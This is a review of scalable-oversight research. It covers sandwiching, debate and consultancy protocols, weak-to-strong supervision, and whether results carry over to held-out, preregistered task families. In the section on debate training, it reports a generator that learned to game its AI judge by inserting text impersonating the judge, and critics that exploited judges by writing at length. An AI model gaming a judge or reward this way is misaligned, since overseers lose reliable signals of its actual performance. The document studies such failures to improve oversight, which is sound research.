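# Held-out and preregistered task families for testing whether oversight protocols generalize

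## What does it mean to test an oversight protocol on unseen kinds of task?

Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let people, or weaker AI models, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. An oversight protocol is one such method written as a fixed procedure, which specifies who plays each role, what prompts the models get, how many turns they take and how long each turn may be. At the end, a judge, who is the person or weaker model, decides which answer is right. Researchers can score a protocol only on tasks with known answers, and they have relied on a fairly small set of these, such as reading comprehension, exam questions, mathematics and code. A protocol that works on these tasks may work only because of features particular to them. Testing it on unseen kinds of task means fixing the protocol and defining failure in advance, then running the protocol on subjects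 and formats that were not used to design it.

### Why supervision gets hard, and how to study it anyway

Developers shape most language-model assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that it can fail once a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably check whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked. People can still rate such answers, but their ratings then track how good the answers look, so training reinforces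 answers that look good.

This makes for an awkward research problem. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can tell whether the protocol worked either.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in a post on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, proposed a way round it called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Cotra's running example was getting health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model trained on a lot of medical text and a lot of unreliable text. The aim would be for people with no medical training to get sound advice from it. Doctors could then mark the result because they know the answer, but they must not take part before that. Replying to a comment on the post, Cotra agreed that the experts,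 and any data from them, should be completely absent from the training process.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model with the technique under study, and stop when they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique using the experts' verdict and start again. The goal is a technique that gets the inner loop right "on the first attempt", without an expert verdict to learn from, across a wide range of tasks. But each pass through the outer loop adds a little of the experts' knowledge of that particular task to the technique, so success on the tenth pass is weak evidence that the technique would work on the first attempt at a different task.

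Their own experiment was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, participants alone scored 57%, the model at its best 66%, and the two together 75%. On QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole story, and the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. (A reanalysis by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggests that participants' own knowledge contributed to the gains.)

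The experiment was small, with four participants per task after the researchers dropped one from each group for scoring far too well unaided to count as a non-expert. A more important limitation here is that participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which tricks worked. A real supervisor of a superhuman system would not get this feedback. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned follow-up work in which participants would practise on one task and be tested on another, which is a small-scale version of testing on an unseen kind of task.

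Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who can describe the software they want in everyday language but cannot review the resulting code.

### The protocols in outline

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

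*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison protocol. A single consultant, either an AI system or a person playing its part, argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will score 50%.

In direct question answering, the judge reads the question and picks an answer without a helper, which shows how well the judge does alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) considers consultancy a weak baseline, because a coin flip decides which answer the consultant argues for, and considers beating direct answering a harder and more informative test. Debate beats direct answering on some tasks but not others, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger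 Models* (2026) also describes the record as mixed.

In weak-to-strong supervision, the supervisor and the model don't converse. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels to see whether it would outperform the small one. In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues see this and scalable oversight as two approaches to the same problem. Protocols such as debate are meant to strengthen the supervisor, while weak-to-strong methods are meant to get good learning from a supervisor that stays weak. They argue that researchers can evaluate both with sandwiching experiments.

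The usual score for weak-to-strong supervision is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's performance, "student" is the performance of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the performance of a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the large model did as well with flawed labels as it would have with correct ones, and 0 means it did no better than the small model.

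PGR is informative only when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is large enough. With a weak score of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one extra point for the student raises PGR by 0.5, and on a test of ordinary size one point is noise. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, every model was already close to perfect on four of its 25 datasets. Those four had no gap to recover and so could not test any method, and the team left them out of its other results.

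### Why one kind of task is not enough

Cotra asked from the start for "scalable and domain-general techniques", and an appendix to the post explains why generality matters. Sandwiching stops being possible once a model is better than every human at a task, because no human can mark the results. Cotra argues that if similar tools have worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, without the experts' knowledge getting into the tools, there is no particular reason to expect them to break when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

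Cotra was openly unsure what this stage would look like, and the argument covers only a small step past human ability. The argument depends mainly on the tool having succeeded in more than one domain. A tool that has succeeded only on health advice might rely on something peculiar to health advice. Its record would then be weak evidence that it will work in the next domain, and even weaker evidence for a domain where nobody can check.

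Radhakrishnan and colleagues give another reason to care whether success carries over between subjects, which is that the domains people can check are not necessarily the easy ones. They suggest that designing secure cryptography may be about as hard as AI safety research, and that people may be better at it mainly because they have put more work into it. If so, much of what supervisors need is generalization from one hard subject to another, and less of it is generalization from easy problems to hard ones. They offer this as an intuition, and think easy-to-hard generalization will be needed eventually.

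*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a training method. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI instead of a person. The paper warns that the tasks most relevant to oversight, those that involve value judgments or have no clear-cut right answer, may behave differently from the ones it tested.

### New questions, new families, written commitments

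A task family is a group of tasks, such as contract-law questions or competitive programming problems, that share a subject and format and are checked in the same way. Researchers use development families to design or adjust a protocol, while held-out families play no part in that work.

Researchers have to judge where one task family ends and the next begins. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult questions, both without an article and with an explanatory article that the debaters could quote but the judge could not see. The questions come from the same source, and grouping tasks by subject alone would put both versions in one family, but they are very different tests for a debate protocol built around quotation.

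The phrase "held out" is also ambiguous. Burns and colleagues had their weak model label a "held-out set of examples", meaning new items from the same dataset. Radhakrishnan and colleagues speak of holding out the ground truth for a domain, which means hiding the experts' answers from the people running the protocol. Neither means keeping a whole task family away from the protocol's designers.

Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the data exist. The Center for Open Science, which helps researchers register their studies, says the purpose is to separate planned tests from unplanned findings, since the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it. Ordinary preregistration needs no approval, but in a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan and a journal provisionally accepts the paper before anyone has seen the results.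 *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that writers sometimes confuse the two.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) explains why a fixed test set does not make preregistration unnecessary, although machine-learning researchers sometimes feel that it does. A fixed test set guards against overfitting to the evaluation data. In a behavioural experiment on AI agents, however, the experiment is itself the evaluation. The researcher can vary its prompts, settings and scoring rules for pennies, and a reader sees only the version that made it into the paper. Oversight experiments use both a set of questions with known answers and a hand-built arrangement of prompts and roles, so they are open to both overfitting and selective reporting.

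A hypothetical case shows what each safeguard would catch. Suppose a team wants to claim that a debate protocol like the one Michael and colleagues used on QuALITY also helps laypeople judge questions about contract law. In the QuALITY protocol, the judge has not read the story, and each debater gets 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. Michael and colleagues settled on this arrangement after pilot runs. Judges reached 84% accuracy on the stories with debate and 74% with consultancy.

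Testing on new questions about new stories would catch the crudest problem, a prompt that happens to suit the questions the team looked at repeatedly during development. It would not show whether the protocol depends on features that all the stories share. Each story contains its own evidence, the judge has almost no prior opinion about the answer because the story is fiction, and a few well-chosen quotations can settle many questions.

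Quotations are less reliable evidence in contracts than in stories. A genuine clause can still mislead, because a definition forty pages away changes its meaning or because a court would refuse to enforce it. Certifying quotations might then help the dishonest debater as much as the honest one. Holding out the whole contract-law family would expose this problem. If judges scored 62% after a debate and 61% on their own, the protocol would have added almost nothing, and testing it on more stories would not have revealed that.

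The team could then raise the quotation limit to 1,000 characters and run the debates again. It could also try employment contracts, then insurance policies, and report whichever came out best. Each step is defensible in isolation, but after the first, contract law has become a development family, even if the team still calls it held out. Preregistration would expose the change. If the team had already published its prompts, limits, choice of contracts and the margin over direct answering that it would count as success, readers could see that the reported experiment was a different one.

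Preregistration doesn't ensure that a study tests a new kind of task. A team could properly preregister a study of new QuALITY questions and still learn nothing about how the protocol performs on contracts. A team could also try many setups first and preregister only the one that worked best. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot history as well, including how many prompts and which models they tried.

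### Where the full design comes from

This design draws on several papers rather than a single founding one. Cotra contributed the demand for generality. Bowman and colleagues contributed the standard of succeeding on the first attempt and the plan to practise on one task and be tested on another. Burns and colleagues provided a partial working example. They checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Vaccaro listed what to specify in writing, from exact model versions to the rule for handling malformed answers.

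*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register an experiment now and run the confirming test on a model that nobody has released yet, chosen by a rule precise enough for an outsider to apply. A similar rule could presumably pick task families as well. This is an extrapolation, because neither this proposal nor Vaccaro's was made for oversight protocols, and the case for using them here depends on how similar the problems are.

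## Do oversight results carry over from one kind of task to another?

Debate is the best protocol to examine for this question because researchers have tried it on more kinds of task than any other. It usually helps the judge when the debaters can read something that the judge cannot. On mathematics, logic, science and code tasks, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, it has helped some judges, done nothing for others and misled a few. Nobody designed these studies as a joint test of generalization, and they differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why the results vary.

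### The same stories, different results

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on image classification. Later studies used the QuALITY questions about short stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not help people who had not read the whole story. Real debates go back and forth, so a follow-up by much the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Readers still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

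The results were different when Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely, let the judge decide when to stop, and hired student debaters from New York University. In 91% of these debates, the judges started within five points of even odds. They finished at 84% accuracy, ten points higher than with consultancy.

That success did not survive a change of debater. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is no detectable difference. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much quotation as the human debaters did, and it was a poor liar. Judges caught it out 87% of the time when it was defending a wrong answer, but reached the right answer only 74% of the time when it was defending that answer. (The comparison is also a little untidy, because the team added consultancy and the AI debaters months after the human debates had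 begun.)

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models did help judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 48% without help, while human judges reached 88% and 60%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where the debaters were trained instead of only prompted, debate also beat consultancy on both hard and easy questions.

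It is less clear that arguing produced these gains. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in Khan and colleagues' results, judges who saw only the verified quotations did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments. On that reading, debate worked on QuALITY largely because it picked the relevant sentences out of a long story. Picking out sentences is useful, but it is weak evidence that debate would help a judge who has all the information and cannot follow it. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing this work, Michael (2024) also cautioned that the result with human debaters came from only one domain.

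### Nine datasets instead of one

Kenton and colleagues reused Khan and colleagues' prompts and set-up wherever they could, so their study comes close to testing an existing protocol on new tasks. But debaters told to supply a "quote" tended to look for lines spoken by a character, and often found nothing in articles without characters, so the researchers changed the word to "passage". They also dropped the quotation system for tasks without an article.

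The experiments used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, with every question reduced to one right and one wrong answer. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had text questions with no hidden information, and one had questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and each of four models served separately as judge.

The tasks cover less than the list of subjects suggests. Mathematics and coding share a single dataset, in which the judge picks between two short Python programs written to solve a school word problem. The logic tasks all come from one set of machine-generated puzzles.

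Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. The harder comparison is with the judge answering alone, without the article:

| Judge | Hidden article | Text, nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | debate worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
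| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | debate better | debate worse | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest. Every judge did better when it could read the article than it did with debate.

When nothing is hidden from the judge, the informative judges are GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues interpret these two judges' results as a small benefit or none, which seems right. A standard correction for testing two judges would double the smaller p-value to 0.074. The image result provides very little evidence about oversight, because the only judge tested was as capable as the debaters.

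Another finding was weaker outside QuALITY. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on QuALITY, which is desirable if debaters keep improving. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect on other tasks. Judge accuracy hardly varied with the debater when nothing was hidden from the judge, and they concluded that the QuALITY result may not generalize robustly.

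Errors in the judge's own reasoning may explain this result. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had already correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

Kenton and colleagues also reanalysed their data for the case where the strong model argues for the answer it believes, instead of one assigned by a coin flip. The model was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who simply trusted it did well. On hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with this "open" consultancy than with the equivalent form of debate. With debate, though, judges were much more likely to notice when the strong model was wrong, which is what oversight is for.

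### A gap between three sets of exam questions

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a smaller move than the one from stories to mathematics. They compared three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions: GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam, which is meant to be at the limit of what AI can do. They kept the questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right.

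Their main aim was to promote a different protocol, in which the two models try to settle their disagreement. For the question of carry-over, the useful comparison is between debate and "double consultancy", where the judge reads arguments that the two models wrote separately. Both give the judge a case for each answer, and only debate lets the models respond to each other. Averaging their figures over two pairs of strong models and two weak judges gives:

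| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 57% | 56% |
| SuperGPQA | 52% | 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 55% |

Letting the models respond to each other made little difference on GPQA, but on Humanity's Last Exam it lowered judges' accuracy by 17 points, to below what they would get by guessing between the two answers. A team that tested only on GPQA would have missed this. Each combination of judge and models had only 72 to 153 questions per dataset, so each combination's figures are noisy, but accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam fell in all four combinations.

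The format and the models stayed the same here, and the subjects overlap, so difficulty seems the most likely explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that following a long exchange may overload a judge on very complex questions, but they did not test that separately.

### When the critic knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks for a rule that predicts which judges debate will help. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A critic then argues that the solution is right or wrong, and a weaker judge labels it as one or the other. Neither side has to defend a view it does not hold, and the judge sees the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic, which is the tougher, open form of consultancy.

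The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The score is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
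|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the two small figures are not, although the experiment could have missed a true gain of up to three to five points. The last column gives the share of reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

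The paper's proposed rule requires that the critic be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge check what the critic says instead of just repeating it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that showed gains. Neither held in the other two, where the critic was not usefully better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

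This is more specific than saying that the debaters should be more capable than their judges, which they were in all five pairings. Debate helped with the larger Qwen debater, which solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but had no effect with the smaller one, which led its judge by 13.2 points.

Still, the rule is based on only five pairings, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis. The two parts of the rule always held or failed together, so the data cannot show whether both are necessary. The code and puzzle pairings also used entirely different models, so it is unclear whether debate helped because the tasks were puzzles or because the models were Gemini and Claude.

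The paper recommends measuring the critic's lead over the judge on the intended tasks before relying on debate. But this measurement requires tasks with known answers, which are missing in the cases where people would most want to use debate.

Two follow-up runs on the larger Qwen pairing show how much debate's gain over consultancy depends on the baseline. In the first, the researchers kept the debates but replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. In the second, they gave the original judge a simpler prompt, and the gain fell to 7.3. The score with debate stayed near 84 in both runs, while the score with consultancy, the baseline without a critic, rose from 69 to 81 and 77 respectively. If gains differ between two kinds of task, part of the difference may likewise come from the baseline.

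### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on the same pool of debates. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, with ten subtopics each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the debates involved no hidden text. Judges chose a statement, read a debate about it, and chose again.

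The 92 people in the main debate condition went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a significant change (p = 0.028). A separate group of 80 went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The human gain is real but easy to overrate. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit those beliefs, which is why the group started below 50%. Most of the improvement came from these people, whose scores rose from 20% to 44%. The group's final score of 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not clearly leave the group as a whole better than chance.

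Results for the models were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and others did not. The title "Weaker AI models do not" is therefore too sweeping. Most of the uninstructed models also had much less room to improve than the people did, because the true statements were probably in their training data.

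One part of the study looks like a direct test of carry-over. Another 89 people answered a question about one subtopic, read the debate on it, and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit of debate transferring across related subtopics, but they report a p-value of 1.0.

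The p-value of 1.0 comes from a test of whether 58.43% is better than chance, which the researchers adjusted upwards for the number of tests they had run. It does not test the difference between 58.43% and 50.56%, because the questions before and after were different. Before adjustment, 52 right answers out of 89 give a p-value of about 0.14. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which fits both no effect and a substantial one, so the p-value of 1.0 does not show that transfer was absent.

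They also argue that people did about equally well afterwards whether or not the final question matched the debate. The scores differ by only 0.8 points, but the interval around that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3. If reading a debate had no effect on answers to the new question, the expected difference would be about seven points, which is well inside that interval. A better comparison would be with people who answered the same second question without reading the debate.

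Even a clear positive result would have shown only that a belief can carry over to a related question. The debaters were instructed to tie their arguments to the general belief. A reader who learns from a debate about American flight bans that Concorde carried paying passengers can use that fact to answer a question about a crash in 2000. The experiment does not test whether the debate protocol works on an unfamiliar kind of task.

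### What might explain the differences

Hidden information is the best-supported explanation for why results differ between tasks. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the same debaters helped the same Gemini 1.5 Pro judge when there was an article hidden from the judge and hurt it when there was none. Most of those datasets also differ in subject, but the study tested the same GPQA questions with and without a hidden article. Even in that comparison, the article gives the debaters something to quote and also makes them more knowledgeable, because it is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Hidden text isn't enough by itself either, since GPT-4 did poorly as a debater on QuALITY, which has it.

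The cleanest evidence on the capability gap is the Qwen rerun in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, since only the judge changed. The benefit shrank as the judge's capability approached the debaters'. The failures of Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B suggest that the gap can also be too wide. Carro and colleagues propose that debate works best in a middle range, but note that they never varied the gap directly. Their human judges fit this idea poorly, because they benefited even though the gap was presumably widest for them. Perhaps the term "gap" conflates knowledge of the subject with skill at judging arguments. A person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules may still be good at spotting a weak argument, whereas a very small model may lack both the knowledge and the skill.

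The difference between people and models as judges is less certain than Carro and colleagues' title suggests. The people in their study started far below the uninstructed models, so a difference in results could come from either the type of judge or the room for improvement. Khan and colleagues found a gain of 28 points for both human and model judges when the story was hidden from them.

Ease of checking remains the least tested factor. A judge can trace a program on a small input or try a rule on a grid, but usually can't do the same with a question from Humanity's Last Exam. However, those tasks also differ in difficulty and in the knowledge they require. The transcript review recorded how often judges checked but didn't control it. The Qwen rerun used a simpler prompt that removed several instructions, including one to work through an example, and accuracy with debate didn't change, but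 this is weak evidence about one judge. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would keep the problems, debaters and judge the same and change only whether the judge could run the disputed code.

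## How does a protocol become tuned to its development tasks, and which splits reveal it?

A protocol becomes tuned to its development tasks as researchers repeatedly run it, see what goes wrong, and change it, keeping the changes that help on those tasks. Some of these changes would help on any task, but others help only on the development tasks, and researchers can't use scores on those tasks to tell the two kinds apart.

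### What researchers adjust

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, is a good example because the team describes much of what it tried. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both a generator, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange, and its verdicts supplied the reward. In the baseline, which had no critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge.

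Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the baseline. Training on the correct answers, which serves as the ceiling, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. It did so after the team had varied a good many things:

| What the team varied | Versions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the critique | None, 50, 100 or 150 words | With no limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. The three limits gave similar accuracy. |
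| Critic's prompt | Be an honest broker, or give the strongest evidence against the solution | After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt. |
| Turns | Critique only, or critique and rebuttal | The rebuttal helped only when the judge was weaker. |
| Judge | Standard, or weakened by removing its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words | The weakened judge was easier to fool. |
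| Rules for the critic | Trained alongside the generator, frozen, or able to draw | Frozen critics and draws did no better than the baseline. |
| Baseline | Judge sees one solution, two rival solutions, or numbered steps | Both alternatives did worse than the single plain solution. |

The word limit mattered most. The researchers think that, without a limit like this, debate training will by default teach the critic to exploit the judge. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, so the result does not depend on one exact number. But the researchers added the limit in response to results on these mathematics problems, where a critic can often point out an error in a few sentences. A flaw in a long contract may take more explaining, and the researchers acknowledge that the limit stops critics from explaining subtle errors in full. Still, a judge that overrates long answers probably does so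 on other subjects too, so some limit may well be useful there.

The team made the validation problems by randomly splitting a single collection of problems in half, so transfer to other kinds of task is untested. The lack of such a test is not evidence of overfitting.

The starting point chosen for the gap also affects the headline number. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. If the gap is measured from that score, as Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak supervisor's own score, debate recovers 76% of it and the baseline without a critic recovers 56%. Both methods are legitimate, but a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

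Specification search means trying many versions of an experiment and reporting the ones that worked. The DeepMind team reported its failures, so readers can see much of its search, but often the search is hidden. Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much choice a hidden search gives a researcher, using the question of whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for handling outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of one experiment, each of which a researcher could defend.

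On the index Vaccaro used, zero means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the 2,430 versions ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the version. Vaccaro adds that someone could pick three models from different companies that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check. A team could do the same with three task families.

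Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration, and the full range overstates the danger a little. The range shows the extremes of a very large set, and some of the spread is probably real, because the nine models may well differ in how strongly they anchor. Still, anyone with a result from one model and one question can't tell how much of it is specific to that combination.

### A worked model of tuning

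Simple arithmetic shows how much of a tuned protocol's advantage might disappear on a new kind of task. Suppose a team tries several variants of a protocol, such as different prompts and word limits. Each variant's gain over the average variant has two parts:

gain on a family = general part + family-specific part

The general part varies between variants with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but for any one variant it is the same on every task family. The family-specific part takes a new value for each family, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team can only see the sum of the two parts.

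The standard deviation of the total is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 points. The best of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 variants scores about 10 points above average on the development family. The general part accounts for 4/29 of the variance and, on average, the same fraction of the winner's gain, so the winner keeps about 1.4 points on a new family.

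New questions from the development family would not expose the problem, because the winner really is 10 points better on that family.

Now suppose the team scores each variant by its average over five families. The family-specific parts partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their average falls to 5/√5, or 2.2 points. The best variant now scores only 5.6 points above average, but 2.5 of those points carry over to new families.

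| How the team developed the protocol | Apparent gain | Gain on new questions, same families | Gain on a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, one family | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 variants, one family | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 variants, five families | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 variants, one family, noisy scores | 11.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

Trying five times as many variants on one family adds more than three points to the apparent gain but only half a point to the gain on other families. Using five families instead of one almost halves the apparent gain and nearly doubles the gain that carries over. A team that wants an impressive development score therefore has a reason to stick to one family, even though using several would make the protocol work better on new ones.

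The first three rows assume that the team measures every gain without error. The last row adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what a 200-question test gives when accuracy is about 75%. With this noise, new questions become useful because they remove the luck from the score, lowering it from 11.5 to 8.8, but they don't remove the family-specific part.

The model also assumes that the two parts are independent and normally distributed, and that the variants are independent of each other. Real variants are often small edits of one another, so 20 of them amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts. Real families may be related too, and then more of the gain would carry over to a closely related family than to a distantly related one.

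The standard deviations of 2 and 5 points are invented. If they were swapped, 8.7 of the 10 points would carry over and there would be little to worry about. The mixed results for debate on different tasks suggest that the family-specific part isn't negligible, but those studies changed too many things at once for us to estimate its size. Testing on one new family wouldn't measure the general part well either, because with the original values the winning variant would do worse than an average one on a new family about four times in ten.

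### Five distances between development and test

The smallest step away from the development tasks is to new questions from the same dataset, which catches prompts that happen to suit particular questions and scores that were partly luck. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found a smaller gap between training and validation problems in the AI judge's rewards than in an answer checker's. It suggests that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a trick that fools the judge on the training problems will also work on new problems of the same kind, so similar scores on the two sets don't rule out such tricks.

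A new dataset on the same subject tests generalization a little further. For a protocol developed on QuALITY, it might contain questions about other stories, written by different people. This can expose reliance on patterns in the original dataset, such as how its question writers made up wrong answers.

Harder tasks matter because oversight is meant for problems at or beyond the judge's limit. On easy problems, a judge can often check the argument unaided, so a protocol may look good without helping much. Difficulty can also change the result even when the format stays the same, as seems to have happened in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of GPQA with Humanity's Last Exam.

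Moving a protocol from one subject to another, for example from short stories to contract law, tests whether its rules, such as the one on certified quotations, depend on the subject.

The largest of the five steps is changing the source of the supervisor's weakness. A judge may be weak because it can't see the story, as in the main QuALITY debates, because it has too little time, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, or because it is a less capable model, as in the DeepMind experiments. A team that moved from stories to legal files to medical records, but hid the text from the judge every time, wouldn't learn whether the protocol helps a judge who has all the information but can't follow it.

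This order is a rough guide, and a change that looks large can be an easy test. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), provides the best evidence for this and is also the closest precedent to oversight. It studies reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better and so do much the same job as a judge. Each test trains a reward model on one dataset, using nothing from a second, and then has it judge responses from the second.

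They built 69 of these shifts in eight categories. Six categories involve a large but obvious change in the skill a task needs, its difficulty, the quality of the responses, the context, the encoding (such as Spanish instead of English), or how closely the task resembles ordinary internet text. The other two test for specific mistakes. "Spurious cues" tests whether the model relies on something that merely correlates with good answers, such as length. "Unwanted personas" mostly tests whether it prefers responses that sound human over responses that follow the instruction.

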